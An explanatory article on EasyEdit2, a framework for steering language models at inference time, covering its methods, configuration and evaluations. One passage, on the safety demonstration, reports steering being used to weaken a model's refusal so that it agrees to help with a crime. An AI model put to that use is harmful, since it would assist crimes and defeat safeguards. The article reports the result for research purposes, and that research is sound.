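# EasyEdit2: a software framework for steering language models at inference time

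## What EasyEdit2 is and how a steering run works

EasyEdit2 is an open-source Python framework for steering large language models. Steering means changing how a model behaves while it generates text, without changing the numbers stored inside it. The framework comes from ZJUNLP, a natural language processing group at Zhejiang University in China, and shares a code repository with the group's older tool, EasyEdit. ZJUNLP announced EasyEdit2 on 3 April 2025, according to the repository's news list. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper dated 21 April, describes the design. The paper appeared that November in the demonstration track of EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference held in Suzhou. Demonstration tracks take papers about working software, and this one mostly describes the tool, with a short set of tests at the end. The code has an MIT licence, which lets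 anyone use, change and redistribute it.

EasyEdit2 puts existing steering methods behind one interface. Xu and colleagues objected that each method came with its own code and required a good deal of expertise, so trying two of them meant doing the work twice.

### Weights, activations and steering vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer combines a token's list with those of the tokens before it and outputs a new list of the same length. These intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called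 a forward pass, and a hundred-token reply takes about a hundred forward passes.

The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Activations depend on the text being processed, and the program discards them once the reply is finished.

Anyone who wants different behaviour from a trained model can therefore change the weights or interfere with the activations. Activation steering does the latter. At a chosen layer, the software adds a further list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activation:

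h′ = h + m · v

Here h is the activation that the layer produced, v is the steering vector, m is a single number called the multiplier, and h′ is what the next layer receives. For example, if h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0.4, 0.1, 0) and m is 2, the next layer receives (1.0, −0.8, 0.5). Real models use far longer lists of numbers. A multiplier of zero leaves the model unchanged, a larger one steers it more strongly, and a negative one steers it in the opposite direction.

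Xu and colleagues give the linear representation hypothesis as the background to activation methods. It holds that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. If so, moving an activation along the direction for joy should make the text more joyful rather than garble it. Real steering vectors are unlikely to isolate a concept so cleanly. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that steering usually applies one fixed change to the model's internal states, although a small and varied set of components governs many behaviours. They argue that strong steering often produces the wanted trait but makes the output less useful overall.

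### Editing facts and steering behaviour

The first version, *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), had a narrower purpose, which was to collect methods for correcting single facts in a model without retraining it. Models need such corrections because their training data goes out of date and some of it is wrong. In one example, the user supplies a question about who is president of the United States and the new answer, Joe Biden. An editing method computes a change to the weights, and the software returns the edited model. A good edit also changes the answers to rephrasings of the question and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and Wang and colleagues measured both.

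Many of the original EasyEdit's methods alter the model permanently, but some do not. ROME rewrites a weight matrix in a single layer, whereas IKE only places the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE swaps hidden states for entries from a codebook kept alongside the model. Xu and colleagues describe EasyEdit as altering the model permanently, and EasyEdit2 as intervening only during the forward pass. ZJUNLP's *The EasyEdit2 Project* describes EasyEdit more exactly, as updating internal parameters or introducing additional ones.

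In daily use, the difference is most noticeable when undoing a change. The older tool can keep a copy of the original weights when the user makes a single edit. For a series of edits, the release notes in EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models* list a rollback command in March 2024, for GRACE only. Activation steering doesn't change the weights, so the user can return to the original model by removing the vector. The user can also adjust the strength of a steering vector, whereas an edited fact is either in place or not.

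Steering makes the old requirement of leaving unrelated answers unchanged harder to meet. A steering vector acts on every prompt while it is switched on, whereas a fact edit targets one question and its paraphrases.

In exchange, steering can reach things that are not facts at all. Xu and colleagues name six intended uses:

- safety, which includes refusing harmful requests, resisting attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, and reducing social bias and leaks of private data;
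- sentiment, such as keeping a supportive tone in conversations about mental health;
- personality, for role-play and for studying how a persona affects a model's other behaviour;
- reasoning pattern, chiefly shortening the long deliberation that some models write out before they answer;
- factuality, where the framework overlaps with its predecessor: updating facts, reducing invented ones and making a model forget chosen information;
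- language features, meaning the language of the reply, its format and its style.

This list describes goals more than results, since the paper reports measurements for safety and sentiment but gives only one example for each of the other four.

### One run, from a pair of sentences to a steered reply

The goal of the short example on the project page is to get joyful answers from a model that otherwise denies having feelings.

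The user first writes a contrastive pair, which is a question with one answer that shows the wanted behaviour and another that shows its opposite. The question is "How do you feel now?" The wanted answer, which the code labels `matching`, is "As an AI, I am filled with joy!", and the unwanted one, `not_matching`, is "As an AI, I don't have feelings." The user also lists two new prompts for later, one about recent changes and one about hobbies. For large collections, the framework has a dataset loader that reads several file types and converts them to a common format.

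Next, the program passes the pair to an object called `BaseVectorGenerator`, which loads the settings and runs each chosen method on each dataset. The group's tutorials usually use contrastive activation addition (CAA). For CAA, the generator runs the model on the question with the joyful answer, runs it again with the flat answer, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first at the chosen layer. With many pairs, it averages the differences to get the steering vector. This example has only one pair, so its difference is the steering vector.

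With only one pair of answers, subtraction does not separate joy from the other differences between them, such as the negation in one and the exclamation mark in the other. Xu and colleagues promote control from a single example as one of the framework's main advantages, but they used 2,000 training instances per behaviour for their own measurements.

The generator returns the vector to the running program and can also save it to disk, in a folder named after the dataset and the method. A later run can then load the saved vector instead of generating it again.

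`BaseVectorApplier` then applies the vector by placing the model inside a wrapper, which is code that holds the active vectors and any steering prompts the user has written. Each time a forward pass reaches the chosen layer, the wrapper adds the scaled vector to the activation. If the user has selected several methods, the wrapper combines them, so a prompt and two vectors can act on the same reply.

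The applier then feeds the fresh prompts to the wrapped model and collects the replies, either for immediate use or in a file for later scoring. The sample settings in the framework's README file, ZJUNLP's *An Easy-to-use Steering Framework for Editing Large Language Models*, allow up to 100 new tokens and use a temperature of 0.9. At that temperature the model draws at random among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. Comparing one steered reply with one unsteered reply is therefore weak evidence of what a vector does, and a user who wants to know should generate several of each.

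Finally, a call to `reset_all` clears the wrapper, and the model answers as it did before.

Xu and colleagues report a result for the same question on Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model further trained to follow instructions. Without steering, the model replied that as an AI it has no feelings, but with steering it replied, "As an AI, I am filled with joy! This is a moment to celebrate!" The mechanism clearly works, but the prompt is the question from the project page's contrastive pair and the reply opens with the wanted answer word for word, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave on a new question. The prompts about recent changes and hobbies would have been more informative, but ZJUNLP lists them on the project page without the replies.

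The example's code applies the vector to everything the model generates until the reset, with no condition that limits it to questions about feelings. It also contains no check on unrelated prompts. The code therefore doesn't support the same page's claim that the example gives a model emotional responses "without affecting other responses".

### What the user sets

A run takes its instructions from configuration files at two levels. The top-level file covers the run as a whole: which model to load and on which processor, which datasets to use, where to save vectors and replies, how long the replies may be, and which methods to run. Each method then has small files of its own, one for generating a vector and one for applying it. The file for applying a CAA vector needs only three lines:

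```
alg_name: caa
layers: [17]
multipliers: [1.0]
```

The first line names the method, the second sets the layer where the vector is applied, and the third is the multiplier m from the formula above. The matching file for generation also specifies layer 17, because a direction measured at one layer may not mean the same thing at another. To apply several vectors at once, the user lists several method files in the top-level file and lists the folders that hold the vectors in the same order.

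The script `steering.py` generates steering vectors and applies them in one run, but ZJUNLP recommends using a separate script for each step. This makes sense because a vector takes a while to generate but no time to rescale, so a user can generate it once and then try it at multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2.

Finding a good layer and multiplier takes trial and error. Xu and colleagues recommend layers in the middle of the model or somewhat later. They also warn that a higher multiplier does not reliably strengthen the wanted behaviour. The effect can rise, fall and rise again, or become unstable. They suspect that one vector may carry competing objectives, or that activation space is less linear than the method assumes, but they leave the question open.

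The group also says that users need little technical knowledge. This is fair for the web demo but somewhat optimistic for the code. The README's instructions, for example, start with filling in the CAA file, but the top-level file shown next points to a different method. Those settings would never produce the CAA vector that is loaded later. The walk-through in EasyEdit's July 2025 blog post, *Take Control of What Your LLM Knows and Does*, points to the CAA file in both places.

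Adding a vector requires access to the model's activations, so the user must run the model from its weights. ZJUNLP lists the LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and GPT series as supported. A closed model behind a company's web interface does not expose its activations, so prompting is the only one of these methods that works on it.

### Ready-made vectors, scoring and the web demo

Users who do not want to make their own vectors can take one from the framework's vector library. Xu and colleagues describe the library as a collection for various scenarios, including "task-specific behavior modulation". ZJUNLP's README lists only safety and sentiment vectors for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a merged vector that combines both behaviours, all from the group's own experiments. There are none for personality, reasoning, factuality or language. A vector made for one model also cannot be used in another, because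 each model learns its own internal directions. For most purposes, then, the library is a set of worked examples, and users have to generate the vectors they need.

The evaluators module scores a steered model's replies. It includes rules, which are fixed formulas; classifiers, which are separate models trained to assign one kind of label; and a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to grade the replies.

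| Evaluator | Type | What it measures | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Rule | How improbable the text is according to a language model | Lower is better |
| Distinctness | Rule | Share of different one-, two- and three-word sequences | 0 to 1, higher is more varied |
| N-gram fluency | Rule | Entropy (spread) of the word sequences | Higher is better |
| GSM | Rule | Whether the answer to a school mathematics problem is correct | Right or wrong |
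| Sentiment | Classifier | Mood of the text | Positive, neutral or negative |
| SafeEdit | Classifier | Safety of the text | 0 to 1, higher is safer |
| ToxiGen | Classifier | Toxicity | 0 to 1, higher is more toxic |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Classifier | Toxicity, according to Google's Perspective API | 0 to 1, higher is more toxic |
| LLM judge | Judge model | Presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, fluency | 0 to 100, with an explanation |

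This table uses "fluency" for two different measures. N-gram fluency rises when a text uses many different word sequences and falls when it repeats itself. It detects a common failure of oversteered models, getting stuck on a phrase, but varied nonsense would also score well. The other measure is the judge model's grade for how the text reads. A claim that steering "preserves fluency" is much weaker if it is based on n-gram fluency than if it is based on the judge's grade.

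The judge exists because no classifier covers every behaviour a user might think of. Xu and colleagues took the idea from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The user names a concept, the software inserts it into a fixed template along with the reply, and a strong model, GPT-4 by default, grades the reply. The module can therefore evaluate any behaviour that someone can put into words, but it depends on another model's judgement and on a paid service.

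The web demo offers the same functions without any code. The group hosts a version online, and users can start it on their own machines with a single command. In one tab, for steering at test time, users can supply one example, pick a ready-made vector, write a steering prompt, or name a concept and have the model write the prompt. For the one-example option, the user enters a question with a positive and a negative completion, sets a strength and a layer, and presses "Steer". The user can then enter any new prompt in a separate box, including questions that the printed example leaves out. The other tab works with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into features which ideally stand for one concept each. Users can search these features by topic and use one to steer the model.

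## The steering methods it supports

EasyEdit2's steering methods differ mainly in how they obtain the change they make. CAA subtracts one activation from another, LM-Steer and RePS learn the change by gradient descent, two other methods take it from a sparse autoencoder, and prompting changes only the input text. These differences determine what data a user has to collect and whether anything needs training first.

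### Activation addition and CAA

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" to steer towards affection. Their method, activation addition, pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model once on each, and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at each token position. The software multiplies these differences by a chosen number and adds them to the activations of a new prompt, starting at a chosen position. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

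Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that this did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their alternative, CAA, averages over hundreds of contrastive pairs, so that the quirks of any one pair matter less:

v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation for the wanted answer and h⁻ is the activation for the unwanted one. In the original method, each pair is a multiple-choice question followed by the letter A or B. The two versions differ by a single token, and the software reads the activations at that token. It then adds the vector, times the multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. All this takes only forward passes, and Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

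For a worked example, suppose that activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and that there are two pairs. The difference h⁺ − h⁻ is (2, 0) for one pair and (0, 2) for the other, so the average is v = (1, 1). With a multiplier of 2, an activation of (0.5, 1) becomes

(0.5, 1) + 2 · (1, 1) = (2.5, 3)

These two pairs would make a poor training set because their differences are at right angles, so v points in a direction that matches neither difference. It is also shorter than either one, about 1.4 against 2, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the training differences point in similar directions. A user can therefore compare the differences before steering to spot a vector that may be unreliable.

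The multiple-choice format is optional in EasyEdit2. The sample CAA settings in ZJUNLP's README turn it off, and the joy example on the project page uses whole sentences, so its two answers differ in more than how joyful they are.

The literature also uses the name DiffMean, for "difference in means". DiffMean takes the average activation over one group of texts and subtracts the average over another. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes it as free of optimisation, which is also true of CAA. The two methods produce identical vectors when given the same complete pairs and token positions, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. DiffMean can also use unpaired texts, but then the two groups may differ in topic as well as behaviour.

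According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which defines CAA as adding a difference-in-means vector, a weakness of the method is that it adds the same amount no matter how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. The multiplier alone therefore does not determine how the steered model behaves.

Xu and colleagues cite activation addition but do not list it among EasyEdit2's methods. CAA with a single pair is similar to activation addition because there is nothing to average, but the two methods differ in where they read and add activations. CAA takes one vector from the answer and adds it throughout the reply. Activation addition keeps the difference between its two short prompts' activations at each token position and adds these differences once, within the new prompt, so they affect the reply only because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

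### SAE feature steering and Steering Target Atoms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and can rebuild the activation approximately from that list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

In this formula, a₁ is the strength of feature 1, d₁ is its direction in activation space, and b is a constant. In SAE feature steering, the user picks a feature whose label fits the desired concept and adds its direction as the steering vector. This requires no contrastive pairs, but it depends on the label being right.

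Steering Target Atoms (STA) combines an SAE with CAA. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a paper from the same Zhejiang group, introduced it because a CAA vector carries other knowledge along with the target behaviour. STA starts from the same questions with wanted and unwanted answers. It passes the activations through the SAE, averages each feature's strength over the tokens of each answer, and calculates two numbers per feature:

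- Δa, the feature's average strength in wanted answers minus its average strength in unwanted ones;
- Δf, the share of wanted answers in which the feature is active minus the share of unwanted ones.

The method keeps a feature, at strength Δa, only if both numbers reach their thresholds, and sets every other feature to zero. It then uses the remaining features' directions to convert them back into an ordinary steering vector.

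Suppose there are 100 questions and the threshold for Δf is 0.2. A feature that is active in only one wanted answer, with a strength of 500, has a Δa of 5 but a Δf of 0.01, so the rule drops it as a fluke. The rule also drops a feature that is active in every wanted and unwanted answer, because its Δf is zero. A feature that is active in 80 wanted answers and 10 unwanted ones has a Δf of 0.7, so the rule keeps it if its Δa is also large enough.

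With positive thresholds, this rule drops every feature that is stronger in the unwanted answers. STA therefore adds signs of the wanted behaviour without removing signs of its opposite, whereas plain CAA does both. The printed formula also adds the constant b to the vector, although b would cancel if one rebuilt activation were subtracted from another. The filter can be fairly loose, since Wang and colleagues set their thresholds at the top 35% of values in their main comparison, though at the top 4% in another experiment.

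In tests on Gemma-2-9B, steering improved as the number of examples rose from 4 to 128 and changed little after that, so a user with a few hundred good pairs probably gains little by collecting thousands.

The main practical limit of both methods is that they need an SAE already trained on the same model and layer. Xu and colleagues mark STA as "not applicable" to Qwen2.5-7B without explaining why. Most likely they had no suitable SAE for that model, since Wang and colleagues used public collections that cover Gemma and Llama. Even for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, public SAEs were available for only three layers.

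### LM-Steer

Xu and colleagues class LM-Steer as an activation method, but it acts after the last layer, where the model turns its final activation into a choice of token. Every token in the vocabulary has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model compares with the final activation to score that token. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replace each embedding e with

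e′ = e + ε · W · e

W is a matrix, a square table of numbers that mixes the entries of the embedding, and ε is the multiplier. The same W is used for the whole vocabulary.

Adding a fixed vector to the final activation would be simpler than using a matrix, but it would raise or lower each token's score by the same amount in every context, much like a list of favoured and discouraged words. With a matrix, the shift also depends on the text so far, so a word can become less likely after an insult and keep its usual probability in a recipe. Han and colleagues found that LM-Steer did better than a learned word list of this kind.

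The drawback is that W has to be learned. Han and colleagues collect labeled texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, which do not have to form pairs. Training adjusts W so that the model gives high probability to texts of the wanted kind when ε is positive, and to texts of the opposite kind when ε is negative. The model's own weights stay fixed. On GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model with under a billion weights, W had about 0.2% as many numbers as the model. That is small for a trained component but far larger than a steering vector. If an activation has 1,000 numbers, a CAA vector also has 1,000, and W has a million.

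Han and colleagues also transferred a learned W to other language models by direct calculation, without new training. Ordinary steering vectors offer nothing similar.

### RePS

ZJUNLP added RePS (reference-free preference steering) after the April 2025 paper. Like CAA, RePS produces a steering vector, but it learns the vector's values through training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with instructions that each have an ordinary answer and a steered answer that incorporates the target concept. They used 72 such pairs per concept and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write the steered answers. EasyEdit2 supplies a dataset of this kind from AxBench.

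Training starts from an arbitrary vector and adjusts it until the model, with the vector added, prefers the steered answers. For each pair, the method calculates

Δ = β · log p(steered) / length − log p(ordinary) / length

where p is the probability that the steered model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning merely by being short. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the steered answer improbable. Gradient descent then changes the vector to raise Δ.

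An earlier method, BiPO, trained vectors in a similar way but rewarded them for keeping the steered model close to the original. Wu and colleagues dropped that reference point, which is why their method is called "reference-free". They argue that steering often aims for text the original model would rarely produce, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

RePS also trains the vector to suppress a concept. During this training, it removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector, or nothing if the activation points the other way. It then adjusts the vector so that the model is more likely to give the ordinary answers. With the vector (1, 1) from the earlier example, both the original activation (0.5, 1) and the steered one (2.5, 3) become (−0.25, 0.25), because they differed only along the vector. RePS uses this removal only in training; the finished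 vector suppresses a concept by plain addition, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* explains, much as CAA does with a negative multiplier. RePS therefore shares CAA's weakness of ignoring how much of a behaviour is already present.

### Prompts and Vector Prompt

The web demo's two prompt methods, hand-written and generated prompts, need hardly any preparation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that prompting often performs strongly, but the size of its effect is hard to control. Changing "be cheerful" to "be very cheerful" is a much cruder adjustment than raising a multiplier from 1 to 1.2. Prompts also depend on the model following instructions, and Wang and colleagues note that the base version of Gemma-2-9B often doesn't.

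ZJUNLP's README also lists a method called Vector Prompt, which generates a vector from a prompt. It probably follows a procedure that Wang and colleagues describe. They run the model on the prompt followed by a space, then on the space alone, and subtract the second run's activations at the space from the first's. The difference captures how the prompt changed the model's activations, and the user can scale it like any other vector. Wang and colleagues built the procedure to compare prompting and steering fairly, using the same wording for both. They also tried averaging the activations over the whole prompt without subtracting anything, but found that this badly damaged the model's general abilities.

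A third approach, decoding-based control, leaves the activations alone and adjusts the choice of the next token, for instance by lowering the scores of words that a toxicity classifier flags. Xu and colleagues name it as one of the framework's three categories, but when they wrote the paper they had only reserved an interface for it. This had not changed by March 2026, when the README's entry for decoding methods still read "To be continue...".

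### Is EasyEdit2 "training free"?

ZJUNLP's project page lists "Training Free" among the framework's features and promises control "without additional training". Further down, the same page describes a module for "the training and application of steering vectors". The label is right for some methods and wrong for others:

| Method | What the user supplies | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Contrastive pairs | Nothing |
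| SAE feature steering | A choice of feature | Nothing, given an existing SAE |
| STA | Contrastive pairs | Nothing, given an existing SAE |
| LM-Steer | Labelled texts | A matrix |
| RePS | Instructions with ordinary and steered answers | A vector |
| Vector Prompt | A prompt | Nothing |
| Hand-written prompt | A prompt | Nothing |
| Generated prompt | The name of a concept | Nothing |

LM-Steer and RePS require additional training, which Xu and colleagues count among LM-Steer's drawbacks. Gradient descent takes more memory and time than forward passes, and the user has to choose training settings, which affect LM-Steer's results strongly. Part of the confusion comes from the README, which uses "training" for making any vector, even a CAA vector, which requires none. The phrase on the front page of EasyEdit's repository, "controllability without retraining", is more accurate, since none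 of the methods in the table retrains the model.

### Merging vectors

A user who wants a model to be both safer and more cheerful can apply two steering vectors together or merge them into one beforehand. EasyEdit2 offers three ways to merge them. Xu and colleagues took the idea from MergeKit, a toolkit for combining the weights of whole models, so the merging techniques TIES and DARE were not designed for steering vectors.

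Linear merging takes a weighted sum or average of the vectors. If two vectors act at the same layer, their weighted sum gives exactly the same result as applying both with those weights as multipliers. TIES is meant to reduce conflicts between the vectors. It sets the smallest entries of each to zero, finds whether positive or negative values dominate at each position, and averages only the values with the dominant sign. For example, the plain average of (3, −1, 0.2) and (1, 2, −0.1) is (2, 0.5, 0.05). If TIES trims the last entry of each, it returns (2, 2, 0), because it leaves out the −1 that would have offset the 2. DARE-TIES drops entries at random instead of trimming the smallest, scales up the rest to compensate, and then handles signs as TIES does.

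The main objection to merging is that two vectors that work separately may not work when added together, because the layers after the steered one process the combined activation nonlinearly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to learn two steering vectors that each steered a language model towards one task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. In another experiment, Hewitt learned a single vector that steered towards a different task at each of four strengths.

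Given these results, a user cannot assume that the sum of two successful vectors will produce both behaviours, or that halving a successful vector's multiplier will produce a weaker version of the same behaviour. TIES and DARE-TIES do not guarantee these outcomes either, because they resolve conflicts between the vectors' entries but do not address how later layers respond to the merged vector.

However, the experiments do not show that merging usually fails. Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so finding some is little evidence of how common they are. A CAA vector for safety and another for sentiment come from separate data, and nothing in their construction pushes the sum towards a third behaviour. Hewitt anticipates this reply and sees no reason to regard averaged activations as more natural than learned vectors, but accepts that some directions may be truly linear.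 RePS vectors do come from gradient descent. Their training uses several multipliers and rewards the same concept at each, which gives some protection against the four-strengths result but no similar protection for sums.

A merged vector therefore needs its own test, on both behaviours and some unrelated prompts, at the multiplier the user intends to use. ZJUNLP's library includes a merged vector for safety and sentiment, but Xu and colleagues report scores only for methods used individually.

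## Tests on safety, sentiment and personality

Xu and colleagues tested four of these methods, one at a time: CAA, STA, LM-Steer and generated prompts. They measured whether steering made a model's text less toxic, which they call safety, and whether it made the text more positive. Members of the same group first reported personality scores in March 2026, after running a larger benchmark with EasyEdit2. CAA beat prompts on every test in 2025, but in the 2026 benchmark prompts did better overall than any steering vector.

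### The 2025 measurements

Xu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For safety, they randomly drew 2,000 comments from a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and adapted them as training data. For sentiment, they drew 2,000 items from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They applied the CAA and STA vectors at layer 24 of Gemma and the CAA vector at layer 16 of Qwen.

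The safety test used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to continue. The defense rate is the percentage of outputs with a toxicity score below 0.5 on Google's Perspective API. For sentiment, the models continued neutral openings. The positive rate is the percentage of these outputs that a classifier from the software company Hugging Face labelled positive. The table gives n-gram fluency in brackets after each score.

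| Test | No steering | CAA | STA | LM-Steer | Generated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, defense rate | 58.29 (4.619) | 64.72 (4.662) | 63.55 (4.672) | 63.80 (4.422) | 58.96 (4.481) |
| Gemma, positive rate | 59.38 (4.901) | 72.76 (4.949) | 72.78 (4.954) | 60.38 (4.147) | 66.96 (4.021) |
| Qwen, defense rate | 58.38 (4.708) | 66.88 (4.371) | – | 73.47 (4.425) | 60.13 (4.676) |
| Qwen, positive rate | 55.54 (5.029) | 66.32 (5.050) | – | 59.38 (3.320) | 62.16 (4.140) |

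CAA had the most consistent results. It raised all four target scores by between 6 and 13 points, and n-gram fluency dropped only on Qwen's safety test. STA, which filters a CAA-style vector through a sparse autoencoder, scored 1.17 points lower than CAA on safety and 0.02 points higher on sentiment. The sentiment scores are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 5,000 outputs, so STA's lead is probably a single output.

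LM-Steer had the best safety score but lost the most fluency. On Qwen, it raised the defense rate by 15 points, to 73.47. In the sentiment test on Qwen, it gained less than 4 points, while n-gram fluency fell from 5.029 to 3.320. This drop suggests the model was repeating itself a lot, and a classifier may well label a repeated cheerful phrase as positive. LM-Steer is sensitive to its training settings, so other settings might have given better results.

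The paper concludes that all the steering methods outperform the baseline. Target scores improved in all 14 comparisons, but fluency fell in nine, including every test of LM-Steer and of prompts.

Some of the gains are also very small. The generated prompt raised Gemma's defense rate by 0.67 points. The percentages fit 1,199 scored outputs slightly better than 1,200, and on that count the gain is eight outputs, from 699 to 707. If the steered and unsteered outputs are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

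√(0.583 × 0.417 / 1,200 + 0.590 × 0.410 / 1,200) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of up to 3.9 points in either direction (1.96 standard errors), and 0.67 is far inside that range.

The independence assumption is not quite right, because both runs presumably used the same test prompts. The true error then depends on how many outputs switched between safe and unsafe, which the paper does not report. A gain of eight would be fairly good evidence that the new prompt helped if ten outputs became safe and two became unsafe, but little evidence if 60 became safe and 52 became unsafe. Many changes in both directions seem much more likely, because a new prompt changes the whole text that the model continues.

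By the same calculation, the prompt's 1.75-point gain on Qwen safety is also within sampling error, as is LM-Steer's 1-point gain on Gemma sentiment if that test used 5,000 outputs. CAA's gains are all well above sampling error.

The safety test also uses Perspective, which scores only how offensive a text is, so polite and accurate instructions for a crime could pass. The test therefore provides little evidence about the framework's other safety uses, such as refusing harmful requests.

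### What the six demonstrations can show

The paper also includes one steered reply for each of the six intended uses. Five come from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, and the reasoning example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The authors chose these examples, which can show that an effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

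The language example is probably the most convincing, because steering changed the language of the answer without changing its content. Asked which club Messi plays for, the unsteered model names Inter Miami in English, and the steered model names the same club in Chinese. In the factuality example, the steered model names Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden, which was the right correction in April 2025. However, Xu and colleagues do not show what happened to rephrased or unrelated questions, which the original EasyEdit was built to check.

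The only evidence on personality in the 2025 paper is one example about consciousness. The unsteered model denies being conscious in the way that humans are, while the steered model answers that it is alive and has feelings. The example shows that steering can change how a model describes itself, but it is not scored, and it doesn't show whether a vector can give a model a stable trait across many conversations.

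The reasoning example is meant to show shorter deliberation. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger, the unsteered model reasons at length and correctly chooses 9.8. The steered model's reply is much shorter but wrong. It finds that the whole-number parts are equal, which is a sensible first step, but then seems to stop. Xu and colleagues present all six cases as successful applications, but a user would surely prefer the long answer here.

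In the safety example, the unsteered model refuses a request for help with a crime, and the steered model agrees to it. Xu and colleagues explain that most current models already refuse such requests, so they showed steering making a model less safe rather than safer. The example is good evidence that steering can weaken a model's refusals, a risk the authors acknowledge, but no evidence that it can strengthen them.

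The demonstrations are also the main support for the claim that one example is enough to steer a model, which Xu and colleagues kept in the abstract published at EMNLP. The joyful reply to the question in their contrastive pair suggests that one example can be enough, at least for that question. But the scores in the table come from 2,000 items per behaviour, so they do not show how well a vector made from one example would do. It would probably do worse, since STA improved with more examples.

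### SteerEval and the personality scores

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the SteerEval benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* and ran all its steering and scoring in EasyEdit2. The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. The coarse level specifies what to express, for example an autonomous personality. The middle level also specifies how to express it, for example by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice. The finest level requires something a program could check, such as using the word "self-authored".

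Each domain has eight concepts at each level, for a total of 72. Each concept has 70 contrastive pairs for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing, which brings the dataset to 7,560 pairs. A language model wrote the pairs, and the wanted and unwanted answers differ in as few words as possible, so the vectors should pick up fewer unrelated differences than in the joy example. Human reviewers checked a random fifth of the data and accepted 94.1% of it.

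The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the last from Meta. The authors compared two kinds of prompt, one with an instruction alone and one with three example pairs added, with three kinds of steering vector:

- PCA, which uses the direction in which the training activations vary most;
- DiffMean, which is nearly the same as CAA when the data comes in pairs;
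- RePS, which learns its vector by gradient descent.

A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, graded every reply from 0 to 4 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which punishes a low grade heavily. Grades of 4, 4 and 2 give a score of 3, and grades of 4, 4 and 0 give 0. These are the overall scores for personality on Gemma:

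| Method | Coarse | Middle | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| PCA | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| DiffMean | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

At the coarse level, DiffMean and RePS do about as well as prompts, though DiffMean needs only 70 pairs and no training. At the middle level, RePS has the best score on Gemma, 3.48 against 3.21 and 3.27 for the prompts. Its replies express the trait more strongly (a concept grade of 3.63, against about 3 for prompts) but answer the question less well (3.22, against 3.73 and 3.84). Whether this trade-off is better depends on the user. On Qwen and Llama, prompts with three examples beat RePS at the middle level.

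The vectors fail at the finest level. DiffMean drops to 0.05, while the prompts score 3.17 and 3.47. The steered replies were fluent and on topic but, like the unsteered ones, lacked the required feature. For seven of the eight concepts, the search for a good strength settled on 1, the weakest value in the published settings, presumably because no stronger value helped. RePS keeps some control on Gemma, where it scores 2.12, but scores only 0.71 on Qwen and 0.86 on Llama.

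An averaged vector probably does poorly here because it adds the same direction at every token. That can push a whole reply towards independence, but the task is to produce one exact word at a suitable moment. A user can request that word directly in a prompt.

On Gemma, the two kinds of prompt average 3.10 and 3.12 across all three domains and levels, compared with 2.56 for RePS, 1.98 for DiffMean and 1.11 for PCA. In sentiment, which the 2025 paper also tested, RePS scores about the same as the prompts at the coarse level (3.21, against 3.18 and 3.35) but lower than them at the finer levels.

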